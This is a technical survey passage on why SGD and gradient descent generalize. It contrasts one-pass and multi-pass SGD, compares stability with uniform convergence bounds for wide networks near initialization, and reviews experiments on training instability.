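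Each lower bound shows only that a bad convex problem exists, so the bounds don't predict that GD will overfit on photographs. The known examples are highly contrived, with losses that record the training set in the parameters and then use that record to find a bad direction. Most of them also start GD at the origin, and Bassily and colleagues acknowledge that a random start would keep GD away from the sharp region that makes their example unstable. The theorem in *Never Go Full Batch* allows random starts and added noise, but only when the dimension is exponential in $n$.

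## Why the first pass of SGD differs from later passes

On the convex problems where full-batch GD overfits, one pass of SGD still has an expected excess risk of at most $1/\sqrt n$ in any dimension. The proof relies on each example being new when SGD uses it, so it doesn't apply after the first pass. It uses neither stability nor uniform convergence and doesn't bound the generalization gap.

### A guarantee without a training error

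Let $g_t=\nabla f(w_t;z_t)$ be the gradient at step $t$ of the first pass. The parameters $w_t$ depend only on the earlier examples $z_1,\dots,z_{t-1}$, so $z_t$ is an independent draw from $D$ and

$$\mathbb{E}[g_t\mid w_t]=\nabla R(w_t).$$

Each step therefore follows a noisy but unbiased estimate of the gradient of the population risk, although nobody can compute that risk.

Let $w^*$ minimize $R$ over the ball. Moving the parameters back into the ball after a step can only bring them closer to $w^*$, so

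$$\|w_{t+1}-w^*\|^2\le\|w_t-w^*\|^2-2\eta\langle g_t,w_t-w^*\rangle+\eta^2L^2.$$

On average, the inner product equals $\langle\nabla R(w_t),w_t-w^*\rangle$, which is at least $R(w_t)-R(w^*)$ because $R$ is convex. Adding up the inequalities for all $n$ steps cancels the intermediate distances. If training starts at distance at most 1 from $w^*$, this leaves

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\mathbb{E}\big[R(w_t)-R(w^*)\big]\le\frac{1}{2\eta n}+\frac{\eta L^2}{2}.$$

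By convexity, the average of the iterates $w_1,\dots,w_n$ has risk at most equal to the average of their risks. With $L=1$ and $\eta=1/\sqrt n$, the expected excess risk of the averaged iterate is at most $1/\sqrt n$. The loss doesn't have to be differentiable, since any subgradient can replace the gradient.

This is a case of online-to-batch conversion. In online learning, a learner chooses $w_t$ before seeing the $t$-th loss, and its regret is its total loss minus that of the best fixed choice. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) proves that gradient steps keep the regret after $T$ rounds below $DL\sqrt T$, where $D$ here is the diameter of the parameter set, even if an adversary picks the losses. When the losses are independent draws from one distribution, the regret divided by $T$ bounds the expected excess risk of the averaged iterate, as *Provable Guarantees for Gradient-Based Meta-Learning*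 (2019) shows.

In the second pass, SGD returns to $z_1$ with parameters that already depend on $z_1$. The gradient on $z_1$ is no longer an unbiased estimate of $\nabla R$, so the derivation fails.

### Low test loss with high training loss

Most generalization theory bounds the test error by the training error plus the size of the gap between them. *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Koren, Livni and colleagues, 2022) gives a convex problem where this approach can't explain the performance of one-pass SGD, because the training error and the gap both stay large while the test error is near its minimum.

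Each example in their problem is a long string of bits, and each bit is one with a very small probability. The loss is the length of the part of $w$ at the positions where the example has ones, plus a steering term. A fresh example rarely has a one at any position that matters, so the population risk is close to zero for every $w$. But if the string is long enough, there is always some coordinate where every example so far happens to have a one. The steering term makes SGD move one such coordinate to $-\eta$ at each step. With four examples, the coordinates might look like this:

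| Coordinate that SGD moves | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After example 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After example 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After example 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The earlier examples all have ones at the coordinate, while later examples have zeros there, so no later step moves it back. In this simplified version, example $i$ ends with a loss of $\eta\sqrt{n-i}$. For $n=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.01$, the first example's loss is about 1 and the average over the training set is about 0.67, whereas the training loss at the origin is zero.

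The gap between test and training loss is therefore about $-0.67$. Adding its absolute value to the training loss, as is usual, bounds a test loss near zero by $0.67+0.67$. For convex losses, Koren and colleagues prove that the population risk of one-pass SGD exceeds its training loss by at most order $1/\sqrt n$, but adding that to a training loss of 0.67 still gives a bound too large to explain a test loss near zero. Their proof also assumes low population risk, which is what needs to be explained.

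Even on-average stability, the weakest form of stability, fails here. By the replace-one identity, it equals the generalization gap, so replacing a training example with a fresh one changes the expected loss at that example by 0.67. Uniform convergence also fails for every class that contains the trained model, including classes chosen after seeing the data. Any valid bound on the size of the gap must be large here because the gap is large, whereas in Nagarajan and Kolter's examples the gap was small and only the bounds were large.

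The gap can also have the usual sign, with the training loss below the population risk. Koren and colleagues give a problem in which it is lower by a constant. The derivation above still applies because it uses only the convexity of $R$, and here the individual losses are not convex but their average is. If we add a penalty to the original problem to make it $\lambda$-strongly convex, the gap can still be of order $1/(\lambda\sqrt n)$. Reducing it to $1/\sqrt n$ takes a $\lambda$ of about 1, which makes the excess risk too large.

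The original construction needs a dimension exponential in $n$. Schliserman and colleagues reduced this to order $n^2$ using differentiable losses, and later work reduced it to order $n\log n$. The dimension can't fall much further, because uniform convergence holds once $n$ is large compared with the dimension.

### What the second pass can do

Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that a second pass at the step size that is best for one pass can raise the excess risk to a constant, however large $n$ is. From the end of the second pass up to $n$ passes, the worst-case excess risk is of order

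$$\frac{1}{\eta T}+\eta\sqrt T,$$

where $T$ counts the steps in all passes. Full-batch GD has the same worst case. The result holds whether or not SGD reshuffles the examples between passes.

The construction needs about $512n$ dimensions and adapts Feldman's losses, where each example penalizes a random half of the available directions. During the first pass, SGD stays at the origin except for tiny movements in one extra coordinate. SGD has no memory besides its parameters, so the construction uses this coordinate to record the examples. Each step roughly writes another digit of the coordinate, so its value after one pass identifies the whole training set.

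In the second pass, the gradients depend on this record and move SGD towards a direction that no training example selected, as in the full-batch constructions. The first pass avoids this because its examples are fresh. If SGD moved towards a direction that no earlier example had selected, each new example would still have a 50% chance of selecting it, and its gradient could correct the move. Full-batch GD has no fresh examples left to correct it because its first step uses the whole training set.

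Smaller steps reduce the damage but slow the training. The table gives the best constant step size for 10,000 examples, ignoring constant factors.

| Passes | Best step size | Order of worst-case excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0006 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.0002 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.000001 | 0.01 |

In the worst case, SGD needs about $n$ passes to recover the performance it had after one. A learner could instead stop after the first pass.

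The constants in the proof are small. At $\eta=1/\sqrt n$, for losses with slope up to 4, they give an excess risk of only about 0.003 after two passes. The one-pass guarantee for such losses drops below 0.003 only with several million examples. The theorem describes how the risk scales and doesn't predict a visible jump on a small dataset.

The stability bound does not distinguish the first pass from later ones. For losses with corners and $\eta=1/\sqrt n$, its $\eta\sqrt T$ term is already of order 1 after the first pass, which makes the bound useless there because the excess risk is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$. After the second pass, the bound is tight because the excess risk can be as large as it allows. Online-to-batch conversion gives a tight bound for the first pass but none for later passes. Vansover-Hager and colleagues leave open how fast the risk can rise within the second pass,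 and whether similar overfitting is possible where uniform convergence keeps the generalization gap small, as it does for linear predictors of bounded norm.

The transition is more gradual when SGD draws its examples with replacement. The chance of drawing a new example falls from 100% at the first step to about 37% at step $n$. Koren and colleagues prove that, after $n$ such steps, an average that gives more weight to the early iterates has an excess risk and a gap that are both of order $1/\sqrt n$. The lower bound of Vansover-Hager and colleagues applies after order $n\log n$ steps, by which time SGD has probably drawn every example.

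### Smooth losses and linear regression

Overfitting sets in much more slowly when the losses are smooth. Zhang, Teng and Zhang proved a rate of $1/(\eta T)+\eta T/n$ for the worst-case excess risk with unbounded parameters. Ignoring constants, for $n=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.01$ this is 0.025 after two passes, 0.10 after ten and 1 after a hundred.

Shrinking the steps avoids even this slow rise. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) extends that result from plain SGD to SGD with momentum, which adds a fraction $\beta$ of the previous step to each new one. With momentum, the excess risk stays at order $1/\sqrt n$ for any number of passes if the step size is proportional to $1-\beta$ and inversely proportional to the number of passes.

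In some problems, more passes help a great deal. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) studies linear regression with $d$ features and label noise of variance $\sigma^2$. For large $n$, one pass leaves an excess risk of at least order $\kappa\sigma^2d/n$ for every step-size schedule considered, where the condition number $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. One pass has too few steps to fit the directions of low curvature. Many passes with a suitable schedule reduce the excess risk to about $\sigma^2d/(2n)$. With $\sigma=1$, 100 features, a million examples and $\kappa=100$, the excess risk is at least order 0.01 after one pass and about 0.00005 after many.

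### Repeated data in practice

Language models have traditionally seen much of their training text about once, while image classifiers go through their training sets many times. The convex theorem covers neither case, but the first part of its argument carries over to networks. During the first pass through independent examples, SGD on a network also follows unbiased estimates of the population gradient. The network's loss on each new batch, measured before the update, is an unbiased estimate of its population risk. The question for a one-pass run is therefore how far SGD can lower this running loss, which memorization can't make misleadingly low. With random labels, for example, the running error would stay at 90% throughout the first pass over CIFAR-10.

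An image classifier that reaches zero training error has usually seen every training image many times, so the online-to-batch argument doesn't apply. Explaining why the classifier generalizes still requires an argument based on stability or uniform convergence.

Developers of language models are also moving towards several passes because text is running short. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared training on repeated text with training on fresh text, using models of 14 million to 2 billion parameters. They calculated how many fresh tokens (words or pieces of words) would have given the same improvement as the repeated ones. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half a fresh token after four or five passes when the model trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes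 at 300 tokens per parameter.

So the second pass doesn't cause a jump like the one in the worst case. Too many passes do eventually raise the held-out loss, and on a fixed amount of text this happens sooner for larger models. With a billion unique tokens, the held-out loss was lowest after about 15 passes for a model with 127 million parameters and after about 4 for one with 2 billion. For the three smallest models, it had not clearly risen even after 64 passes.

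In the main grid of experiments, training on repeated text gave a higher loss than equally long training on fresh text, and the gap depended almost entirely on the number of extra passes times the number of parameters per unique token. With five unique tokens per parameter, the fitted formula gives a gap of about 0.004 bits per byte after two passes and 0.03 after eight. The worst-case constructions also need many parameters per example, but these measurements don't test whether the networks overfit by the same mechanism. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay or dropout, and they note that weight decay reduces the gap.

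In another of their experiments, they trained models on the same text for the same number of passes, but in one version they repeated each portion several times in a row before moving on to the next. This nearly closed the gap between the loss on unseen text and the loss on text already used for training, but it raised the held-out loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte.

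## Wide networks near initialization, analysed both ways

Stability and uniform convergence can both be used to prove that very wide networks generalize when their weights stay close to their random starting values. In this setting, the two can be compared on the same problem, with the same algorithm and the same assumption about the data.

### A network that is almost linear in its weights

Take a network with one hidden layer of $h$ units,

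$$\Phi(w;x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt h}\sum_{j=1}^{h}a_j\,\sigma(\langle w_j,x\rangle),$$

where each $a_j$ is fixed at $+1$ or $-1$ and GD trains only the $w_j$. Let the inputs have length at most 1, and let the activation $\sigma$ have slope at most 1 and second derivative at most $c$. Each unit contributes to the output with a factor of $1/\sqrt h$, and the units don't interact, so the second derivative of the output with respect to the weights is at most $c/\sqrt h$. Taylor's theorem then gives

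$$\big|\Phi(w;x)-\Phi(w_0;x)-\langle\nabla\Phi(w_0;x),w-w_0\rangle\big|\le\frac{c\,\|w-w_0\|^2}{2\sqrt h}.$$

The softplus activation $\log(1+e^u)$ has $c=1/4$. With 10,000 units and weights at distance 10 from their initial values, the linear approximation is off by at most 0.125, while the linear term can be as large as 10.

Training such a network therefore amounts to fitting a linear model whose features are the entries of $\nabla\Phi(w_0;x)$. The inner product of these features at two inputs is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. They showed that in the infinite-width limit, training follows the corresponding kernel method exactly.

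Most of the proofs assume that these features separate the two classes with a margin $\theta$ (the papers usually write $\gamma$). This means that some unit vector $v$ satisfies

$$y_i\,\langle\nabla\Phi(w_0;x_i),v\rangle\ge\theta\quad\text{for every training example.}$$

Moving the weights a distance of about $(\log T)/\theta$ along $v$ then reduces the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-y\Phi})$, to about $1/T$ on every example. So some network near initialization fits the data.

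The margin depends on the labels. It can't exceed the average of $y_i\langle\nabla\Phi(w_0;x_i),v\rangle$ over the training set, which is at most the length of the average of the vectors $y_i\nabla\Phi(w_0;x_i)$. With random labels these vectors mostly cancel, and the mean square of that length is at most $1/n$. So $n\theta^2$ is at most 1 on average, and a bound of order $1/(n\theta^2)$ is vacuous, as it should be. Uniform stability can't distinguish true labels from random ones, but the margin can, as *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2019) also points out.

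### Stability when the loss is almost convex

Without convexity, each shared step can multiply the distance between two runs by $1+\eta\beta$. For a wide network the factor is much closer to 1. With $u=y\Phi(w;x)$ and a convex loss $f(u)$, the second derivative in the weights is

$$f''(u)\,\nabla\Phi\,\nabla\Phi^{\top}+f'(u)\,y\,\nabla^2\Phi.$$

The first term never contributes negative curvature, and the second contributes at most $|f'(u)|\,c/\sqrt h$. Making the network 16 times wider cuts this bound by a factor of four, which brings the loss closer to convex.

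Richards and Kuzborskij (2021), in *Stability & Generalisation of Gradient Descent for Shallow Neural Networks*, used this to analyse GD with the squared loss and smooth, bounded activations. The two runs stay together for $T$ steps if the width is at least of order $(\eta T)^3$, and their proof that the training loss also falls raises this to $(\eta T)^5$. With a constant step size and up to $n$ steps, the expected gap is then of order

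$$\frac{\|\hat w-w_0\|^2}{n},$$

where $\hat w$ is the nearest network to the start that fits the data exactly. They need neither a margin nor decaying steps. If the labels are noisy, stopping early enough brings the risk down to the noise level as $n$ grows.

*Stability and Generalization Analysis of Gradient Methods for Shallow Neural Networks* (Lei, Jin and Ying, 2022) reduces the required width to order $(\eta T)^3$ by proving a tighter bound on the distance between the two runs. With $n=10{,}000$ and $\eta T=100$, that bound falls from order 10 to order 0.1, and the width falls from $10^{10}$ to $10^6$, ignoring constants. The excess risk is of order $1/\sqrt n$ if the best network lies at a bounded distance from the origin. The result also covers SGD, which needs order $n$ gradient evaluations, compared with order $n^{1.5}$ for GD.

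The logistic loss allows a much better result because its slope is never larger than its value. Taheri and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width*, compare a run on all the data with a run that leaves out example $i$. The distance between them satisfies

$$\delta_{t+1}\le\Big(1+\frac{2\eta c}{\sqrt h}\,\ell_t\Big)\delta_t+\frac{\eta}{n}\,f_i(w_t),$$

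where $\ell_t$ is the larger of the two runs' training losses and $f_i$ is the loss on the missing example. As training succeeds, the loss becomes more nearly convex and the missing example pushes less.

If a network at distance $\rho$ from initialization fits the data almost perfectly, then $\eta$ times the sum of all the training losses is at most of order $\rho^2$. The pushes then add up to order $\rho^2/n$ on average over the examples, and the stretching factors multiply to at most $e^{O(\rho^2/\sqrt h)}$, which is bounded if $h$ is at least of order $\rho^4$. Under the margin assumption, $\rho$ is about $(\log T)/\theta$, so the generalization gap is of order $1/(n\theta^2)$ and the required width is of order $1/\theta^4$, up to powers of $\log T$.

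Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar (2024), in *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods*, extended the argument to $K$ hidden layers. The layers interact, and the bound on the second derivative of the output at distance $\rho$ grows to order $\rho^{3K}/\sqrt h$. Keeping this bound small requires a width of order $\theta^{-(6K+4)}$. The gap is of order $e^{O(K)}/(n\theta^2)$. The factor $e^{O(K)}$ comes from the bound on how fast the output can change with the weights at initialization.

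The proof by Taheri and colleagues also gives a bound that can be computed from the training curve alone. The expected gap is at most $2.2/n$ times the sum of the training losses over all steps. If the loss averages 0.1 over 1,000 steps on 12,000 examples, the bound is 0.018. In experiments on two-class versions of MNIST and FashionMNIST (small images of clothing), with networks of two hidden layers, this estimate followed the measured gap closely. However, they could not check whether the networks were wide enough for the theorem, and they used one training set per experiment instead of averaging over training sets.

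All of these proofs need a second derivative, which ReLU units lack where their input is zero. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) says that stability analysis has had limited success so far for deep networks. It studies the smallest-norm network that fits the data, rather than the path gradient descent takes during training. A different optimizer also needs a new proof. Cayci (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss–Newton in Overparameterized Models*, gives one for a method that rescales each step by an estimate of the curvature. Extra width tightens the stability bound for this method too.

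### Uniform convergence on the region that training visits

The same nearby solution also helps the uniform convergence analysis. If GD never moves much further than $\rho$ from its initialization, the bound only has to cover networks in that region. Those networks are almost linear in their weights, so their Rademacher complexity is close to that of a linear class with weights of norm $\rho$, which is of order $\rho/\sqrt n$. This argument doesn't need a second derivative, so it applies to ReLU networks.

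Ji and Telgarsky carried this out for one hidden layer, with a width of order $1/\theta^8$ and a gap of order $1/(\theta^2\sqrt n)$. For a fixed margin, GD then needs about $1/\epsilon^2$ examples to reach a test error of $\epsilon$, while they proved that about $1/\epsilon$ are enough for SGD. Chen, Cao, Zou and Gu extended the GD result to deep networks in 2021. Their analysis gives two bounds. The first grows like $4^K\sqrt{h/n}$, so it gets worse with width. The second grows only like $K^{3/2}/\sqrt n$ but adds a term that shrinks slowly with width, as $h^{-1/6}$.

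For a while stability therefore had the better rate, $1/n$ against $1/\sqrt n$. The difference came from the way the proofs used Rademacher complexity. For a smooth, non-negative loss, Srebro and colleagues had shown in 2010 that every function in the class satisfies, up to logarithms and smaller terms,

$$R(w)-R_S(w)\lesssim\sqrt{R_S(w)}\;\mathrm{Rad}+\mathrm{Rad}^2.$$

If the complexity is 0.05 and the training loss is 0.0025, the right-hand side is 0.005, a tenth of the usual bound. When training reduces the loss to order $1/n$, the bound is of order $\mathrm{Rad}^2$, or $\rho^2/n$. Lei, Wang, Ying and Zhou reached the $1/n$ rate for shallow ReLU networks in 2026, and Li and colleagues reached it for deep ones.

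Li and colleagues also had to avoid the exponential dependence on depth. Earlier proofs tracked the effect of a weight change through the network one layer at a time and lost a constant factor at each layer. Li and colleagues instead bounded this effect at a finite set of inputs, chosen so that every possible input lies very close to one of them. The size of this set is exponential in the depth, but the union bound uses only its logarithm. Near initialization, the output then changes by at most order $K^2$ times the distance the weights move, which leads to the factor $K^6$ in their final bound.

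### The two sets of results

The table omits constants and logarithmic factors. The input dimension is $d$, and the rates assume a training loss close to zero unless otherwise noted.

| Result | Method | Activation | Width | Depth factor | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richards and Kuzborskij | Stability | Smooth | $(\eta T)^5$ | One hidden layer | $\lVert\hat w-w_0\rVert^2/n$ |
| Lei and colleagues | Stability | Smooth | $(\eta T)^3$ | One hidden layer | $1/\sqrt n$ with noisy labels |
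| Taheri and Thrampoulidis | Stability | Smooth | $1/\theta^4$ | One hidden layer | $1/(n\theta^2)$ |
| Taheri and colleagues | Stability | Smooth | $1/\theta^{6K+4}$ | $e^{O(K)}$ | $1/(n\theta^2)$ |
| Ji and Telgarsky | Uniform convergence | ReLU | $1/\theta^8$ | One hidden layer | $1/(\theta^2\sqrt n)$ |
| Chen, Cao, Zou and Gu | Uniform convergence | ReLU | $K^{22}/\theta^8$ | $4^K$ or $K^{3/2}$ | $1/\sqrt n$ |
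| Lei, Wang, Ying and Zhou | Uniform convergence | ReLU | $1/\theta^8$ | One hidden layer | $1/(n\theta^2)$ |
| Li and colleagues | Uniform convergence | ReLU | $n^3d\,K^{16}/\theta^8$ | $K^6$ | $1/(n\theta^2)$ |

Taheri and Thrampoulidis give all their constants, so their row can be worked out in full. Take softplus units, a margin of 0.1, outputs between $-1$ and 1 at the start, and ten million steps of size 1 on ten million examples. The expected gap in logistic loss is at most

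$$\frac{24\,(2+\ln T)^2}{\theta^2n}\approx0.079,$$

and the training loss is at most 0.016. Every wrong prediction costs at least $\ln2\approx0.69$, so the expected error rate is at most about 14%. With one million examples the same calculation gives 105%.

The theorem requires $256\,(2+\ln T)^4/\theta^4$ hidden units, or about 280 billion. This number depends only weakly on the amount of data. Going from one million examples to ten million raises it by a factor of 1.7. The nearby solution is at distance 181 from the initialization, but with so many units, a typical unit moves by only about 0.0003.

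When restricted to the region that GD visits, uniform convergence matches stability in its dependence on $n$ and on the margin, and it covers ReLU networks. Its dependence on depth is polynomial rather than exponential, which is better for very deep networks but not necessarily for moderately deep ones. Taheri and colleagues don't specify the constant in their exponential, but if their factor were $4^K$, it would be smaller than $K^6$ for networks of two to nine layers and larger from ten layers on. A width of $K^{16}/\theta^8$ is enough for Li and colleagues' training guarantee, but their bound on the test loss requires $n^3d$ times that width, whereas the width in the stability results for classification grows only with powers of $\log n$. Li and colleagues' bound holds with high probability over the training set, while the stability bounds hold on average.

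Both methods give $1/(n\theta^2)$ because they start from the same fact about optimization, that a good solution lies at distance $\rho$, and derive from it a gap of order $\rho^2/n$. In the stability proof, $\rho^2$ limits the total effect of removing an example. In the uniform convergence proof, it limits the size of the region. For these networks, both explanations therefore rely on the same property of the data.

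Both analyses fail when that property is missing. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, where two-sided uniform convergence and uniform stability both fail, the largest possible margin $\theta$ is about $6/\sqrt n$. So $n\theta^2$ stays at about 36 as $n$ grows, and a bound of order $1/(n\theta^2)$ does not shrink.

Their measurements on MNIST suggest that practical networks may be in a similar position. With a fixed margin, $\rho$ should grow only like $\log n$, but it grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$ in the depth-5 networks trained one example at a time. $\rho^2/n$ therefore falls no faster than $n^{-0.2}$, which is slower than the test error fell.

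The predicted rate does appear in noisy XOR, a small synthetic task outside the theorems' range. The label depends on two of the $d$ coordinates, and the rest are random signs. The margin is of order $1/d$, so the bound of Li and colleagues is of order $d^2/n$ for $n$ examples. They trained ReLU networks with only 128 hidden units and measured a test error of about $0.15\,d^2/n$, which is 8% for 6 coordinates and 64 examples.

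### The cost of fixed features

A third line of work compares the network directly with the kernel method, without bounding the generalization gap. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that after $T$ steps of GD the mean squared difference between the two predictors is at most of order $C^Kd\,(\eta T)^4/h$, where $C$ depends on the activation. Combined with known guarantees for kernel regression, this gives the network an excess risk of order $n^{-2r/(2r+s)}$, where $r$ measures how smooth the target function is and $s$ measures how rich the kernel's function class is. No method can improve on this rate for all such targets. With $r=1/2$ and $s=1$, the rate is $1/\sqrt n$, and the width must be of order $n^{2.5}d$ for a fixed depth. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks*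 (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves the same rate for ReLU networks with a width polynomial in the depth.

In the regime these theorems cover, the network performs as well as a kernel method but no better, because its features stay as they were at random initialization. Noiseless XOR shows how severe this limitation can be. Let each input be $d$ random signs and the label be $x(1)\,x(2)$, the product of the first two. The initial features are no better suited to this pair of coordinates than to any other of the $d(d-1)/2$ pairs, and the known guarantees in the near-linear regime require about $d^2$ examples.

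Taheri and colleagues analyse a network with quadratic units, $\frac{1}{2h}\sum_ja_j\langle w_j,x\rangle^2$, and a step size equal to the width. They use the loss $-y\Phi$, for which the average update is easy to follow. The average of $y\,x(k)\,x(l)$ is 1 when $k$ and $l$ are the two relevant coordinates and 0 otherwise, so one step changes unit $j$ by

$$w_j(1)\to w_j(1)+a_jw_j(2),\qquad w_j(2)\to w_j(2)+a_jw_j(1),$$

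and leaves its other weights alone. The combination $w_j(1)+a_jw_j(2)$ doubles at every step. It starts at about $1/\sqrt d$, and after order $\log d$ steps it dominates everything else in the unit.

The network has then learned which features matter, and $d$ examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem uses batches of $d\log^{14}d$ examples, but in the experiments a network with 20 hidden units reached a test error below 1% with batches of $3d$. The weights move far from their initial values, so neither $\rho^2/n$ nor the near-linear proofs apply. Each batch contains new examples, so the result also doesn't explain why networks generalize when they train repeatedly on the same data.

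### A kernel that follows training

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel*, let the features change. They study gradient flow, the limit of GD with infinitely small steps, and define a kernel that accumulates the agreement between two examples' gradients over the whole of training:

$$k_T(z,z')=\int_0^T\big\langle\nabla f(w_t;z),\nabla f(w_t;z')\big\rangle\,dt.$$

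The loss at any point $z$ after training is exactly its initial loss minus the average of the kernel $k_T(z,z_i)$ over the training examples $z_i$. This kernel depends on the training set, so a bound for one fixed kernel doesn't apply. Chen and colleagues use stability to show that different training sets give similar kernels, and then bound the Rademacher complexity of the resulting small function class.

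Let $\Delta$ be the fall in training loss. The leading term of the bound is of order

$$\frac{\sqrt\Delta}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}k_T(z_i,z_i)}.$$

If the coherence of the gradients stays at a constant $\alpha$, this term simplifies to $\Delta/\sqrt{n\alpha}$, where $n\alpha$ is roughly the number of examples whose loss falls after a step along one example's gradient. For orthogonal gradients that number is 1, and the term equals the fall in training loss. If the number is 100, the term is a tenth as large. Unlike the earlier coherence bound of Chatterjee and Zielinski, this term shrinks substantially when the gradients align.

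For an 18-layer ResNet trained by SGD on all of CIFAR-10, the computed term correlated well with the measured gap. The supporting theorem is weaker than the experiment suggests, because for non-convex losses the bound on how much the kernel can differ between training sets still grows exponentially with training time.

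## Are trained networks stable?

The stability theorems for wide networks apply only while the weights stay close to their starting values. Researchers can measure stability directly in networks trained in the usual way by training a network, replacing one training example, training again in exactly the same way, and comparing the results.

### Replacing one example

In *On the Algorithmic Stability of SGD in Deep Learning*, Karp and colleagues (2020) ran this experiment with ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They used training sets of 15,000 to 50,000 images and trained 40 pairs of networks at each size. Both networks in a pair started from the same weights and saw the same batches in the same order, except that one image differed in one batch of every epoch.

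Nobody can measure uniform stability exactly, because it is a maximum over all datasets and all test points. Karp and colleagues instead computed a lower bound, the largest change in cross-entropy (the usual training loss for classifiers) across 10,000 test images and all 40 pairs.

The first test of the method used logistic regression, a linear classifier with a convex loss, on MNIST digits split into two groups. As the training set size $n$ grew from 800 to 12,800 images, the gap in loss, the estimated stability and the distance between the two weight vectors all fell at nearly the same rate, between $n^{-1.05}$ and $n^{-1.13}$. The convex theory predicts $1/n$ for a fixed number of steps.

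The networks behaved differently:

| Data and training | Gap in cross-entropy | Estimated uniform stability |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, no momentum | $n^{-0.18}$ | $n^{-0.09}$ |
| CIFAR-10, no momentum | $n^{-0.48}$ | no decrease |
| CIFAR-10, momentum 0.9 | $n^{-0.35}$ | $n^{-0.17}$ |

For networks trained on CIFAR-10 without momentum, increasing the training set from 15,000 to 50,000 images cut the generalization gap by 44% but did not reduce the stability estimate. The design favoured the stability explanation, because every network trained for 100,000 steps, so SGD used the changed image about 850 times in CIFAR-10 training sets of 15,000 images but only 256 times in those of 50,000.

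These numbers describe the worst case. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a single test image on which one network is confidently wrong can determine the estimate. The sizes also span only a factor of 3.3, a short range for fitting an exponent.

The distance between the two networks' weights didn't shrink enough to explain the gap either, and over some ranges it grew. Dividing by the size of the weights removed most of the growth but didn't produce a clear decrease. One possible explanation is that ridges in the loss send the two runs into different valleys. Karp and colleagues tested this by measuring accuracy along the straight line between the two sets of weights. On CIFAR-10, accuracy dropped sharply along the line with momentum and slightly without it. On SVHN, it didn't drop at all. The SVHN pairs were therefore far apart in the same basin, meaning a convex region of roughly equal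 loss, and they suggest that convex problems with large enough basins might show the same failure.

### One bit is enough

A change much smaller than a new training example also has a large effect. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) changed the last bit of one 32-bit weight in the first layer of a 14-layer ResNet, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313, and kept everything else identical. After three epochs on CIFAR-10, one network was 41% accurate and the other 31%. Both ended near 90%, but they classified some test images differently. The table shows how often two trained networks disagreed when only one bit differed at the start and when every random choice in training differed.

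| Data and network | One bit | Every random choice |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-14 | 10.6% | 10.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 20.6% | 20.7% |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 0.30% | 0.56% |

Linear models were immune: a one-bit change didn't alter a single test prediction. Adding one hidden layer was enough to bring the effect back.

This suggests why the distances in the replacement experiment didn't shrink. The first time SGD uses the changed example, it moves the weights by far more than one bit. In Hardt and colleagues' proofs, a larger training set helps because the changed example contributes a smaller share of the updates. But if the final distance hardly depends on the size of the first disturbance, shrinking it doesn't help. Karp and colleagues didn't include a control in which only one bit changed, so their estimates can't separate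 the effect of changing an example from the effect of any disturbance.

*Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (Ly and Gong, 2025; published in Nature Machine Intelligence in November 2026) studies how the outcome of training depends on the size of a disturbance, using about 500,000 trained networks. The main example is a convolutional network with 12,036 weights, trained on MNIST with half of the labels wrong. Ly and Gong trained pairs of these networks from nearly identical starting weights, varying the difference over ten orders of magnitude. The chance that a pair ended with different sets of units switched off barely changed with the size of the difference, and it was 48% when the weights differed only in the last bit. The two networks disagreed on about 2.9% of inputs however close they had started. The result also held on a deterministic processor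 with a fixed batch order, so hardware noise wasn't the cause.

Their explanation is that the regions of starting points leading to different outcomes are "riddled" with one another, meaning that any start that leads to one outcome has others arbitrarily close to it that lead to a different one. They support this in detail for a model with four weights, but for deep networks they report only signs consistent with it. The main deep-network example also has fewer weights than MNIST has training images, so it is a doubtful stand-in for an overparameterized network. However, they found the same signs in ResNets and in BERT, a language model.

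Small step sizes restored reproducibility. On MNIST with true labels, disagreement fell from 3.5% at a step size of 0.1 to 0.4% at 0.001. For BERT, trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative, it fell from 27% to 0.1%. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2026) likewise found that gradient descent is unpredictable near the largest step size at which it converges and stable at smaller ones. But in most of Ly and Gong's settings, step sizes small enough to restore reproducibility also worsened training performance.

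### Unstable predictions, stable error rates

This sensitivity undermines proofs that bound the distance between two runs' parameters and worst-case guarantees for a fixed random seed, which Karp and colleagues estimated. It doesn't by itself create a generalization gap.

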